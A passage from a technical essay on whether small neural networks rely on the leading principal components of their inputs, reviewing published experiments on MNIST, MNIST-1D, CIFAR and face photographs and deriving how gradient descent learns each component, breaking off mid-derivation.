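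Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, combine both tasks in a linear network with one set of hidden units and two sets of outputs, one for the labels and one for rebuilding the input. The total error is the label error plus λ times the reconstruction error, where λ is now a number that we choose. At λ = 0, the best hidden units are those of label regression, and as λ grows they approach the leading components. The choice of λ makes no difference if the similarities between images and the similarities between labels have the same K leading directions, where K is the number of hidden units. (The condition is exact if we replace the labels with their least-squares predictions, since label noise that no input predicts cannot change the best directions.) Balestriero and LeCun report that real image datasets never fully meet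 their condition, although images with plain backgrounds come closer than photographs.

### Examples with two inputs

Two small datasets show how much the scale of the inputs can matter. Each has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and normally distributed inputs that are independent within each class.

In dataset A, x₁ is noise with variance 100. The other input, x₂, has a mean of +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The gap between the means adds 2² = 4 to the variance of x₂, for a total of 5. The first principal component is therefore x₁, which contains no information about the class. The second is x₂. Guessing the class from the sign of x₂ is wrong only when a value falls more than two standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time.

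In dataset B, x₁ has class means of ±20 and a standard deviation of 10 within each class, so its overall variance is 100 + 400 = 500. The other input is noise with variance 1.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x₁ | 100 | 500 |
| Variance of x₂ | 5 | 1 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy using only the first component | 50% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy using only the second component | 97.7% | 50% |
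| Σxx⁻¹Σxy, the best direction for predicting the label | (0, 0.4) | (0.04, 0) |

B is A with the inputs in different units and in the opposite order. The informative input is ten times larger and the noise ten times smaller. A network with one hidden unit, trained to the optimum on labels, does equally well on both. Keeping only the leading component preserves all of the signal in B and none in A, although that component explains over 95% of the variance in both.

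The best direction can also include an input that is uninformative on its own. Let x₁ = n and x₂ = n + s, where n is noise with variance 100 that is unrelated to the label, and s is the informative input from A, with class means of ±2. Two neighbouring pixels are similar when they share the same lighting but differ slightly at an edge. The first principal component is close to (1, 1) and explains 98.8% of the variance, but gives an accuracy of only about 54%. Using x₂ alone gives about 58%. The regression direction is (−0.4, 0.4), which subtracts x₁ from x₂, cancelling the noise and restoring the 97.7% accuracy.

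None of these formulas fully describes a narrow network with ReLU units. Reduced-rank regression minimises squared error rather than maximising accuracy, and it uses only the covariance between inputs and targets. It therefore finds no direction when the inputs are isotropic Gaussians and the label depends on whether |w·x| is large, a case where comparing class averages also fails. Two ReLU units with weights w and −w can compute |w·x| exactly as the sum of their outputs. The linear solution shows that predicting labels doesn't in general favour the leading components, but we can't use it to determine which directions a particular ReLU network uses.

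### Ten classes and nine directions

The linear classifier for MNIST needs at most nine directions, because only the differences between its ten scores matter. With C classes, the limit is C − 1. The softmax probabilities have the same limit, because subtracting the first score from every score divides every exponential by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fewer directions are sometimes enough. For example, if ten classes lie at the points 1 to 10 on a line and a single number t gives an input's position on it, then giving each class c the score ct − c²/2 makes the class nearest to t score highest.

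In any network that ends in a linear layer and a softmax, the probabilities also depend on at most C − 1 directions in the space of the previous layer's outputs. This is true for any images, whether that layer has 50 units or 5,000.

This is a reason for caution about a finding by Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*. They started with an 11.1-million-parameter convolutional network (called ResNet16 in some parts of the paper and ResNet18 in others) that classified CIFAR-10 with 93.07% accuracy. They froze its convolutional layers and replaced its final linear layer with a new three-layer network, which they trained on the 512 numbers that the convolutional layers produce for each image. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that weights not needed for the task fade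 away. The new network reached 92% accuracy, and its first layer depended on only nine directions among the 512 numbers. They concluded that the classification task is inherently nine-dimensional.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine is exactly C − 1. The original network had a linear layer in the same position, so at most nine directions among the 512 numbers were already enough for 93% accuracy. The replacement was nonlinear and could have used more, but it didn't need to, and weight decay works against directions that don't help. The nine directions may therefore reflect the number of classes instead of any property of the images. Repeating the experiment with only five of the classes would help distinguish these explanations, since about four directions should remain if the number of classes is responsible.

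Beneventano and colleagues also match the ten unusually large eigenvalues of MNIST's pixel covariance to the ten digits, and the three of CIFAR's to the red, green and blue channels. But the covariance matrix contains no labels, so a count of ten is weak evidence of a link to the digits. The CIFAR explanation is weaker still, because they averaged the three colour channels into one before computing the covariance.

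The nine directions are also not directions in pixel space. Each of the 512 numbers is the output of many nonlinear layers, and the pixel changes that affect it most differ from one image to the next. Beneventano and colleagues describe the nine-dimensional space as nonlinear. A network could depend on nine such numbers and still be sensitive to all 3,072 pixel directions, so the finding does not support the premise that a few input directions carry most of the information about the label.

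## How accurate leading components and very small networks are

We can test the first two premises of the deflationary explanation by projecting real images onto a few directions and counting a simple classifier's mistakes. On MNIST, both premises hold for accuracies up to about 97% if "a few" means 30 or 40 directions. Three directions are too few, and the leading components are a poor choice for photographs.

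### Simple classifiers on MNIST

*The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun and Cortes, lists dozens of published error rates. In the table below, the rows with a year show some of these rates converted to accuracies. The other rows come from *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks*, a 2015 web page by a hobbyist who published the code for each method.

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
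| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 784 pixels | 82.4% |
| Linear classifier (1998) | 784 pixels | 88.0% |
| Separate components for each digit | 784 pixels | 94.6% |
| Network with 300 hidden units (1998) | 784 pixels | 95.3% |
| Quadratic classifier (1998) | 40 leading components | 96.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 784 pixels | 96.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 30 leading components | 97.4% |
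| Network with 800 hidden units (2003) | 784 pixels | 98.4% |

Even the crudest method is far more accurate than random guessing, which gets 10% right. It averages the training images of each digit, multiplies a test image pixel by pixel with each of the ten averages, adds up the products, and picks the digit with the largest total (with all the images scaled to the same length).

The table lists one score for the linear baseline, 88%, but reported scores on MNIST vary. Logistic regression, which is the same model with its weights fitted through the softmax, usually scores about 92%, and *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) reports 94%. The differences presumably come from training. A small network that scores 90% therefore beats the first of these baselines but not the other two.

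Replacing the pixels with principal components cannot raise this ceiling by much. An image's coordinate along each component is a weighted sum of its pixels, so a linear classifier on the components is also a linear classifier on the pixels. The projection can improve its accuracy only by reducing overfitting. The deflationary explanation can therefore account for scores well above 92–94% only if the classifier is nonlinear.

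The quadratic classifier of LeCun et al. computes ten weighted sums of a constant and the 820 products of pairs of the 40 coordinates (squares included). Its error rate is 3.3%, both in the original paper and in the list by LeCun and Cortes. The classifier uses only 40 of the 784 directions, which hold about 82% of the variance according to *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016). It still beat the 1998 networks with 300 and 1,000 hidden units, which had access to every pixel. However, the 2003 result shows that those networks were not close to the best their type can do.

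This classifier is simple in form but uses 39,570 numbers: 40 × 784 = 31,360 for the projection and 8,210 for the ten weighted sums. LeNet-1, an early convolutional network, reaches 98.3% accuracy with about 2,600 parameters, less than a tenth as many.

The nearest-neighbour results come closer to a direct test of the second premise, because nearly the same rule runs on both pixels and components. The rule finds the training images closest to a test image and copies their label. With one neighbour and all 784 pixels, the hobbyist's program got 96.7% right in about 25 minutes. With three neighbours and 30 components, it got 97.4% right in about half a minute. The comparison is imperfect because the number of neighbours also changed, but discarding 754 directions evidently didn't reduce the rule's accuracy.

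How networks exceed 97.4% accuracy remains an open question. A network that reaches 98.4% may use low-variance directions, or it may apply a better rule to the leading components. Training the same strong classifier once on 40 components and once on all the pixels would help distinguish these explanations.

### Two or three components

*Dimension Reduction with Non-degrading Generalization* (2015) reports that nearest-neighbour classification makes about six times as many errors with two components as with all the pixels. Images rebuilt from two components show some of what is lost. In *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits*, a rebuilt 5 resembles an 8 or a 3, and a 7 resembles a 9. With 50 or more components, the rebuilt digits keep nearly all their visible detail.

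Yevick and Hutchison (2023), in *Neural Network Characterization and Entropy Regulated Data Balancing through Principal Component Analysis*, trained two networks on the first three principal components alone. One was linear and connected the three inputs directly to ten softmax outputs, using 40 parameters. The other added hidden layers of 512 and 50 ReLU units, for a total of 28,208 parameters. They tracked test accuracy for each digit during training and averaged the curves over 30 runs.

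The two networks settled at similar accuracies for most digits, although one has 700 times as many parameters as the other. With so few input numbers, the extra parameters could add little. Accuracy varied a great deal between digits. Both networks did best on 0 and 1, followed by 3 and 7. The linear network did worst on 5 and 8, and the nonlinear one on 5 and 9.

Yevick and Hutchison attribute this ranking to where the digits lie in the space of the components. The first component roughly measures how circular a shape is, so the 0s gather at one end and the 1s at the other, with few other digits nearby. The 3s and 7s lie towards opposite ends of the second component. The 5s and 8s are near the centre, where they overlap with several other digits, and the 9s overlap with the 4s and 7s.

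They also repeated the experiment with randomly rotated digits. Both networks distinguished only 0 and 1 well, and the other digits had almost identical distributions in the space of the three components. Rotation makes some digits ambiguous (a 6 can become a 9), but a person can still tell a rotated 3 from a rotated 7, so much of the information about the digit remains in the images. However, rotation now produces a large part of the variance, and the leading components describe that instead.

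Another test used only the 4s, 7s and 9s, with the components recomputed from those images. Accuracy on these digits was higher than when all ten digits were included. Part of the gain must come from having fewer possible answers, but the new components also no longer capture the difference between a 0 and a 1. A component's usefulness for telling certain digits apart thus depends on which other images are in the dataset.

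### Networks with very few parameters

LeNet-1's 98.3% is the best-documented score for a network in the tiny range. Because it is convolutional, it may still depend on many directions.

A user of a statistics forum claims 98.2% accuracy for a network with only 702 parameters. The user links to an implementation, but the score needs an independent check. The network must share weights between positions, shrink the images first, or ignore some of the pixels, because 717 pixels vary across the MNIST training set and a separate weight for each would already exceed 702 parameters.

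*Neural Networks (MNIST inference) on the "3-cent" Microcontroller* describes a network built for a chip with 64 bytes of working memory. The network classifies digits shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and gets 90.07% of the test images right. It has 1,696 weights, each limited to −2, −1, 1 or 2, which together occupy 424 bytes. Its hidden layers are 16 units wide, and the weight count is consistent with a 64–16–16–16–10 network without biases (1,024 + 256 + 256 + 160 = 1,696).

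This is impressive engineering, but 90% accuracy is weak evidence about what a hidden layer adds. Logistic regression on the full images does slightly better, though with more than four times as many parameters. A fairer baseline would be a linear classifier on the same 8-by-8 images, which would need 650 parameters.

The larger networks in the same project are more relevant to the first premise. The best of them reached about 98.5% on 8-by-8 images and about 99% on 16-by-16 images. Shrinking an image to 8 by 8 replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with roughly their average, so apart from rounding, it projects the image onto 64 fixed directions, which were chosen without using the labels or the covariance matrix. On MNIST, 64 directions are therefore enough for about 98.5% accuracy, and they need not be principal components. Coarse averages and leading components probably overlap a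 good deal, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

When memory was very limited, the 8-by-8 images gave better results than the 16-by-16 ones. The first layer takes up most of a small network, and 8-by-8 images shrink that layer to a quarter of its size. The most accurate tiny network may therefore use a coarse projection because it saves parameters, even though the projection discards useful detail.

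### Some pairs of digits need more

A single score for all ten digits hides large differences in difficulty. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained separate networks to distinguish five pairs of digits. Each had one hidden layer of 2 to 64 ReLU units and a single output. Kumar looked for the smallest width at which training was stable across three random starts and the F1 score exceeded 0.90. (F1 combines the share of a network's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. For two equally common digits it is usually close to the accuracy.)

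| Pair | Hidden units needed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 3,145 |
| 1 and 7, 5 and 6 | about 10 | 7,861 |
| 4 and 9 | 12 to 24 | 9,433 to 18,865 |

Kumar interprets these widths as the minimum capacity for each task. Strictly, though, capacity is what a network could compute with the best possible weights, and by that standard the widths are too high. A single ReLU unit can reproduce any linear classifier on images. The unit uses the classifier's weights and a bias large enough to keep the weighted sum positive for every image, so the ReLU passes the sum through unchanged, and the output unit subtracts the extra amount. If a linear classifier can separate 4 from 9 with an F1 above 0.90, one hidden unit is enough for that task. Kumar's experiments do not include a linear classifier for comparison.

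Some of Kumar's observations also suggest that training is the obstacle. On the pairs of medium difficulty, networks with fewer than eight units scored well or failed depending on the random start. On the digits 4 and 9, a network with 12 units did better than one with 16. The results are therefore better evidence of how wide a network must be to train reliably with this procedure than of how many directions the task needs.

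The ordering of the pairs is more informative because it matches the digit positions Yevick and Hutchison found. The easiest pair, 0 and 1, sits at opposite ends of the first component, while 4 and 9 overlap in the first three. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) finds a similar contrast by measuring how much accuracy a trained two-digit network loses when every weight is reduced to its sign. The loss is small for 0 and 7 but approaches 50 percentage points for 7 and 9, which leaves the network close to guessing. The agreement is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the hard pairs differ mostly along components with less variance.

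Kumar also removed the smallest weights from trained networks without retraining them. In a 24-unit network that distinguished 4s from 9s, removing 95% of the weights left about 940 and barely changed the F1 score. The pruned network had few enough parameters to count as tiny, but every hidden unit still responded to some of the images, so it still computed 24 different weighted sums of the pixels.

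### A dataset that separates the methods

A linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network all score above 90% on MNIST, which makes it hard to see what each design contributes. Greydanus built MNIST-1D to widen the gaps between their scores. Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers instead of an image, and the dataset has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

Greydanus's program makes an example from one of ten templates, each a sequence of 12 hand-picked values that looks like a digit when plotted. It adds 36 to 60 points, shifts the pattern to a random position and rescales it. It then adds noise and a steady slope, smooths the noise into bumps that could be mistaken for parts of a digit, and reduces the result to 40 points.

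| Test accuracy (%) | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94 | 32 | 32 |
| Fully connected network | over 99 | 68 | 68 |
| Convolutional network | over 99 | 94 | 56 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | over 99 | 91 | 57 |
| Human expert | over 99 | 96 | about 30 |

The random shift is probably the main reason logistic regression does poorly. A linear classifier has one fixed weight for each position, but a digit's peak can fall at position 10 in one example and position 25 in the next. Averaged over many examples, the ten digits look much more alike. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it can detect the peak wherever it falls. The recurrent network, which processes the sequence one point at a time, has a similar advantage.

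Logistic regression's 32% accuracy also limits what a linear rule can achieve after any linear projection, because logistic regression can already use any direction, whether its variance is high or low. A nonlinear rule on a few directions might do better, but the fully connected network, which can learn both the directions and the rule, reaches only 68%.

For the last column, Greydanus applied the same random reordering of the 40 positions to every example. Like the pixel shuffling in Li and colleagues' experiments, this preserves all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and all the information about the label. A method that projects the data onto leading components and then applies a rule that ignores position would score the same before and after, but the convolutional network's accuracy drops from 94% to 56%. At least on this dataset, its advantage must come from the order of the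 points, and the variance of the data alone cannot explain it.

### Photographs

For an optimal linear network, the best directions for predicting a label can differ completely from the leading components. Balestriero and LeCun measured how much the two differ on seven image datasets. Their measure, alignment, is how much of the label a linear rule can predict from the first k components, divided by how much it can predict from all of them.

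If the classes are of equal size and the data have mean zero, we can calculate it one component at a time. Let λⱼ be the variance along component j. Take the mean position of each class along that component, square it, average the squares over the classes, and divide by λⱼ. Calling the result qⱼ, we get

alignment(k) = (q₁ + … + qₖ) / (q₁ + … + q_D),

where D is the number of components. The measure never decreases as k grows, and it reaches 1 when k = D. Because of the division by λⱼ, what counts is how far apart a component places the classes relative to its overall spread.

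The two-input examples from the discussion of narrow networks illustrate alignment(1). In dataset A, the first component is pure noise, so q₁ = 0. The second has class means of ±2 and variance 5, so q₂ = 4/5 and alignment(1) is 0. In dataset B, q₁ = 400/500 and q₂ = 0, so alignment(1) is 1. In the example where both inputs share the same noise, the first component holds 98.8% of the variance, but q₁ is about 0.010 and q₂ about 0.790, so alignment(1) is only 0.013.

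On the real datasets, Balestriero and LeCun found that alignment is already high for images without backgrounds, such as Arabic digits, when k is about 20% of the number of input dimensions. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, that would be about 157 components, which is more than "a few". They also found that alignment is lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but 10 classes instead of 100, and that the difference is largest for small k. On TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64 colour photographs in 200 classes, alignment grows only in proportion to k. The leading tenth of the components then accounts for roughly a tenth of what a linear rule can predict, so a component's rank is almost unrelated to its usefulness.

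Alignment covers only linear prediction, and linear rules classify photographs poorly. Balestriero and LeCun therefore ran a second experiment with ResNet9, a convolutional network much larger than any network in the tiny range. They computed the principal components of a dataset and projected every training and test image onto either the leading or the trailing components. They trained a network from scratch on the projected images and measured its accuracy. They varied the share of variance kept and ran the experiment with and without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

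On TinyImageNet, the network reached 45% accuracy with the leading components that hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the trailing components that hold 20%. The projected photographs suggest that this is because the leading components keep broad patches of light and dark, which are often not enough to identify an object, while the trailing ones keep more of the fine detail.

This is strong evidence that variance is a bad guide to usefulness in photographs, but the two sets of components overlap and differ greatly in size. Their shares of the variance add up to 110%, so the components they have in common hold about 10% of it. The eigenvalues of photographs fall steeply, so the trailing set almost certainly contains most of the 12,288 directions and the leading set far fewer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 100 trailing components would beat 100 leading ones.

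Nor are the leading components useless, although the paper's title calls features learned by reconstruction "uninformative". With 200 classes, guessing would give about 0.5%, so 45% means that they carry a good deal of information about the label. (Since each network was trained afresh on projected images, neither score reveals which directions a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on.)

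Images without backgrounds are again the exception. Balestriero and LeCun write in the main text that the trailing components give higher accuracy at every level of filtering, but in the caption to the accuracy curves they exclude datasets without backgrounds, where the two tasks are better aligned. The caption fits their alignment results better. They also found that the advantage of the trailing components depends on the number of classes, the resolution and whether the images have backgrounds.

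A third experiment supports the same conclusion without projection. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and gave one autoencoder in each pair an additional training signal from the labels. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy from the hidden values could vary from 50% to almost 90%. The details that identify an object evidently contribute so little to the pixel variance that an autoencoder can gain or lose them with hardly any effect on reconstruction error.

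### Which data satisfy the second premise

Part of MNIST's good fit comes from how the images were prepared. LeCun et al. scaled every digit to the same size and centred it, which removed much of the variation in size and position before any principal components were computed. In some experiments they also straightened slanted digits, which improved accuracy by reducing variation unrelated to which digit was written. LeCun and Cortes report that accuracy rose from 88.0% to 91.6% for the linear classifier, from 95.0% to 97.6% for nearest-neighbour classification, and from 95.3% to 98.4% for the network with 300 hidden units.

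Putting such variation back lowers accuracy. When MNIST digits are randomly rotated, the first three components are enough to identify little besides 0 and 1. Random shifts are part of the reason logistic regression reaches only 32% accuracy on MNIST-1D. In photographs, lighting and backgrounds vary far more than the details that distinguish one kind of object from another.

The second premise is therefore most plausible for simple shapes that have been centred, scaled and turned upright on a blank background, and that belong to a few clearly different classes. MNIST fits this description, and 30 to 40 leading components are enough for about 97% accuracy on it, though telling a 4 from a 9 takes more than the first few. The premise fails for photographs with many classes, so an explanation that works for MNIST needs to be tested again before we apply it to other images.

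## Whether training leads a network to the leading components

The third premise of the deflationary explanation is that trained tiny networks use the leading components. Training might lead them to do so even when other directions predict the label better, because gradient descent, the standard training method, learns faster along directions with more variance. The strength of this effect depends on training length, step size and the network's initial weights.

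### Gradient descent, one component at a time

At each step, gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The effect of variance is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model predicts a target from a weighted sum of its inputs. We subtract the means and write zᵢ for an input's coordinate along the i-th principal component. These coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, λ₂, and so on. If bᵢ is the covariance of zᵢ with the target, half the average squared error is

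½(λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + …) − (b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …) + a constant.

No term contains two different weights, so each weight moves independently of the others. The slope of the error with respect to wᵢ is λᵢwᵢ − bᵢ, which is zero at the best value, wᵢ* = bᵢ/λᵢ. With very small steps, the weight follows the equation

dwᵢ/dt = −λᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*),

where t is the step size times the number of steps. The distance to the best value shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the variance. From a start at zero,

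wᵢ(t) = wᵢ*(1 − exp(−λᵢt)).

Suppose the two variances are 100 and 1. At t = 0.1, the first weight has covered 99.995% of its distance and the second only 9.5%. The second weight takes until t = 4.6 to cover 99%. Larger steps can't close this gap, because a step of size μ multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − μλᵢ, and with any step above 0.02 the first weight overshoots by more each time. With a step of 0.01, the first weight reaches its target in one step and the second needs about 460 steps to cover 99% of its distance.

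All of this concerns how fast the model learns. Given enough training time, every weight on a component with nonzero variance reaches its best value, and the model becomes the least-squares predictor described earlier.

A model can also learn quickly along a component and end up not using it. In dataset A, one of the earlier two-input examples, the first component is pure noise with variance 100, so b₁ = 0 and the best weight for it is zero. A model that starts with both weights at zero never uses that component and has 97.7% accuracy from the first step. If the first weight starts at a random value, training shrinks it toward zero quickly, at a rate of 100, because the component's variance is high.

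The bias is more of a problem when two inputs share the same noise. In the earlier example, x₁ was noise and x₂ was the same noise plus a small signal, and the best predictor subtracted one from the other. That subtraction lies almost entirely along the second component, which has 1.2% of the variance. Applying the formula to this dataset gives:

| Training time t | Distance covered, first component | Distance covered, second component | Accuracy |
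|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 2% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 22% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 92% | 97.7% |

A model stopped at t = 0.01 has nearly finished learning the leading component, but its accuracy is barely better than guessing. A model stopped at t = 0.1 is quite accurate, although it has covered less than a quarter of the distance along the component that matters for accuracy.

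### Deep networks with wide layers

Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, extended this result to deep linear networks, which have several layers. The layers still multiply out to a single matrix, so we can follow its weights for each component. After t steps of size μ, the weights for component j are approximately

rⱼᵗ × (their starting values) + (1 − rⱼᵗ) × (their best values), where rⱼ = 1 − μLdⱼ.

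Here L is the number of layers, and dⱼ is the variance along the component multiplied by the number of training images. This is the formula for linear regression with the speed multiplied by L. The proof requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input, and the approximation becomes exact only as the width goes to infinity and the step size to zero. The approximation also holds only for the earlier part of training, though a weaker version holds for longer.

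To test the prediction, Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten linear networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. The weights for the leading components were the first to reach their best values and the first to become similar across the ten networks, which had different random starts. Ten linear convolutional networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. The best weights were often larger for low-variance components, as expected from bᵢ/λᵢ, but the networks still learned the leading components faster after correcting for this.

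On whitened photographs, the weights for all components converged at the same rate. Whitening also eliminated a known difference in how fast two-layer linear networks fit real and shuffled labels. The networks fitted real labels faster on ordinary photographs, but fitted both equally fast on whitened ones. This is probably because real labels depend more on the leading components, while fitting shuffled labels requires low-variance ones.

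Ordinary convolutional networks are harder to study because no single matrix describes them. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 of them on five classes of small mammals and, during training, tested them on images projected onto the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the training data and then fell. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising for longer. They conclude that the networks rely on the leading components early and learn to use others later. Accuracy could also have fallen because the networks had learned to use fine detail and did badly on images without it, even if they still used the leading components.

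In another experiment, they changed the labels instead of the test images. They projected photographs of two classes onto the first P components, found the best straight boundary between the classes there, and relabelled every image on the wrong side of it. The new label depends on a single direction built from the first P components. Convolutional networks learned the new labels fastest with P = 10, slower with P = 50, and slowest with P = 500. Shuffling the original labels first gave much the same result, so the effect doesn't depend on leading components being natural cues for the class.

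The bias explains less about these networks than about linear ones. Networks of the same design tend to learn a dataset's images in a similar order. Whitening nearly eliminated this agreement in linear networks but reduced it much less in VGG-19, a large convolutional network. However, whitening cut the agreement by about half among the fifth of the images that VGG-19 learned fastest. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that the leading components control early training and that other factors gradually take over.

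They also prove a result for a network with one layer of ReLU units, but it covers only the start of training. The result assumes that every input x is as likely as −x, and that the units come in pairs with opposite weights. This pairing makes the network exactly linear at the start, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so its first steps resemble those of a linear model, as expected.

### Small starting weights change the order

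Other work on deep linear networks gives a different order of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived exact solutions for such networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2014) and analysed a two-layer version in more detail in 2019. The 2019 analysis assumes whitened inputs, as Hacohen and Weinshall point out, so input variance cannot affect the order. The covariance between inputs and outputs determines it instead. This covariance breaks down into modes, each of which pairs an input direction with an output pattern, and the network learns the strongest modes first.

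A single hidden unit is enough to show why. Suppose it multiplies one coordinate z by an input weight p and then by an output weight q, so that the prediction is az with a = pq. Let z have variance λ and covariance b with the target. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to the other weight times b − λa. If p and q start out equal, it follows that

da/dt = 2a(b − λa).

While a is tiny, the λa term hardly matters, and a grows exponentially at the rate 2b. The variance only determines where the growth stops, at a = b/λ. (Whitened inputs are the case λ = 1.)

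For example, one component might have variance 100 and covariance 0.1 with the target, and another variance 1 and covariance 0.5. In linear regression from a zero start, the first component's weight is halfway to its best value at t = 0.007 and the second's at t = 0.69. In the two-layer model, if a starts at one millionth in both cases, the first is halfway at about t = 35 and the second at about t = 13. The two-layer model learns the low-variance component first because that component has the larger covariance with the target.

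The difference comes from the starting weights. Hacohen and Weinshall's wide layers start with random weights large enough for the network to respond to every component at once, so it behaves much like a single layer. With very small weights, each mode starts near zero and grows in proportion to its covariance with the target. This calculation doesn't need wide layers, but it assumes that each component predicts its own output pattern. In most real datasets, the components and modes do not correspond this closely.

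### Principal components as a sign of failed training

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) links a close match with the principal components to poor training. Park and colleagues trained networks to predict people's ages from UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 colour photographs of faces. Each photograph supplies 12,288 input numbers, and each network has one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. They varied the step size and the spread of the random starting weights, and trained each network for 300 passes through the data.

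They then compared the first layer's leading singular vectors, the directions in pixel space along which its weights were largest overall, with the principal components of the photographs. They measured overlap as the absolute value of the inner product of two unit vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 12,288 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.007.

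| Training conditions | Outcome | Leading directions of the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable steps and starting weights | Low error on test photographs | Facial features; small overlap with the components |
| Steps too weak for the random starting weights | Little learning | Random patterns; small overlap |
| Steps somewhat too large | Training settles on a poor solution | High overlap with the leading components |
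| Steps far too large | Training never settles | No meaningful structure |

Where training worked, networks with different random starts also converged on similar sets of directions, so the facial features were not specific to one run. The results were broadly the same for a network with three hidden layers.

Park and colleagues explain the match with the components by how each training step changes the first layer. Each training photograph changes a hidden unit's weights by a multiple of the photograph itself, and the multiple depends on the current error. When steps are too large, the error fluctuates with no stable relation to the photograph, so the weights accumulate photographs multiplied by more or less random numbers. This sum varies most along the directions in which the photographs vary most, which are the leading components, so the network learns how the photographs vary without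 learning much about age.

Linear regression suggests another reason. If two components have variances of 100 and 1, each training step with a step size of 0.021 multiplies the first weight's distance from its best value by −1.1 and the second's by 0.979. The first weight swings more and more widely while the second converges, so the leading component comes to dominate the weights because the step size is too large for it.

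Park and colleagues also report that, in the regime with high overlap, networks with different random starts learned similar first directions but different later ones. If several directions in every network closely matched the same components, those directions would also be similar across networks, so the match may be strong mainly for the first component. The paper's exact theory predicts where training succeeds or fails, but it assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, which have no leading components. The evidence about components therefore comes from the experiments and the approximate argument about accumulated photographs.

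These results are compatible with Hacohen and Weinshall's. A network can settle its weights for the leading components first and still end up with its largest weights elsewhere, since the best weight bᵢ/λᵢ is often larger where the variance is low. (By the same token, a small weight on a high-variance component can have a large effect on the output.)

### A hidden direction that one unit can find

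Even without labels, a network can also learn a direction that the covariance matrix doesn't reveal. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) constructed data with two special directions, u and v, in otherwise random noise. The data have extra variance along u, so u is the first principal component. Along v, the data are scaled to have the same variance as the noise.

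In their main example, a normally distributed number with variance 1 sets the position along u. A second number, which affects the position along v, is −√2 when the first lies between about −0.67 and 0.67, and +√2 otherwise. The two numbers are uncorrelated because positive and negative values of the first cancel out, but the size of the first determines the second.

The network is an autoencoder with a single hidden unit that uses the same weights to encode and reconstruct the input. Without an activation function, it learns the first principal component and nothing about v. With a ReLU, its weights align partly with u and partly with v. So even a network with one hidden unit need not learn the leading component.

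In the theory, a random starting direction in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with u and with v. The overlap with u grows exponentially because the extra variance along u pulls the weights toward it. The overlap with v then changes at a rate proportional to the square of the overlap with u. The unit therefore learns the leading component, u, first, and this helps it find the hidden direction, v, because the two numbers are dependent.

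Success depends on the activation function. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, fails in this example. For some other data, in which the second number depends on the cube of the first, tanh succeeds and ReLU fails. Simulations with 2,000 inputs agreed with the theory. The linear and tanh autoencoders missed v, while those with ReLU and several similar functions found it, given enough examples.

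The linear autoencoder nevertheless had lower reconstruction error on both training data and new data. Bourlard and Kamp's bound already implies that no hidden unit can beat principal component analysis on squared error over the training data. But when Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned weights to predict a label that depended on position along v, the linear autoencoder did no better than chance and the ReLU version did much better.

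The shared weights probably matter here. The earlier trick of keeping a smooth unit's input small, so that it acts almost linearly, works only if separate output weights can scale the result back up. With shared weights, shrinking the input also shrinks the output.

### What carries over to tiny networks

Most of the evidence for a bias towards leading components comes from wide networks. Hacohen and Weinshall's deep linear networks have about 6.3 million weights, and the face network has about 3.1 million. The single-unit autoencoder is an exception, tiny in both width and parameter count, with 2,000 weights for its 2,000 inputs, but its data are artificial.

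Hacohen and Weinshall's theorem does not cover a network like 784–16–10. In a deep linear network, the other layers modify each step by matrices, and the proof relies on these staying close to the identity, as they do when the layers are wide. One of them is the first layer's weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Its off-diagonal entries would be zero if it were the identity, but at the start they are typically about 1/√m in size, where m is the width. That is 0.03 for 1,024 units and 0.25 for 16. Errors of 0.25 across 784 inputs mix the steps for different components, so the simple formula no longer applies.

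A weaker limit on speed does hold at any width. Let δ be the rate at which the error on an image changes as we change one hidden unit's weighted sum. The slope for that unit's weight along component j is the average of δzⱼ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most

(the root-mean-square of δ) × √λⱼ.

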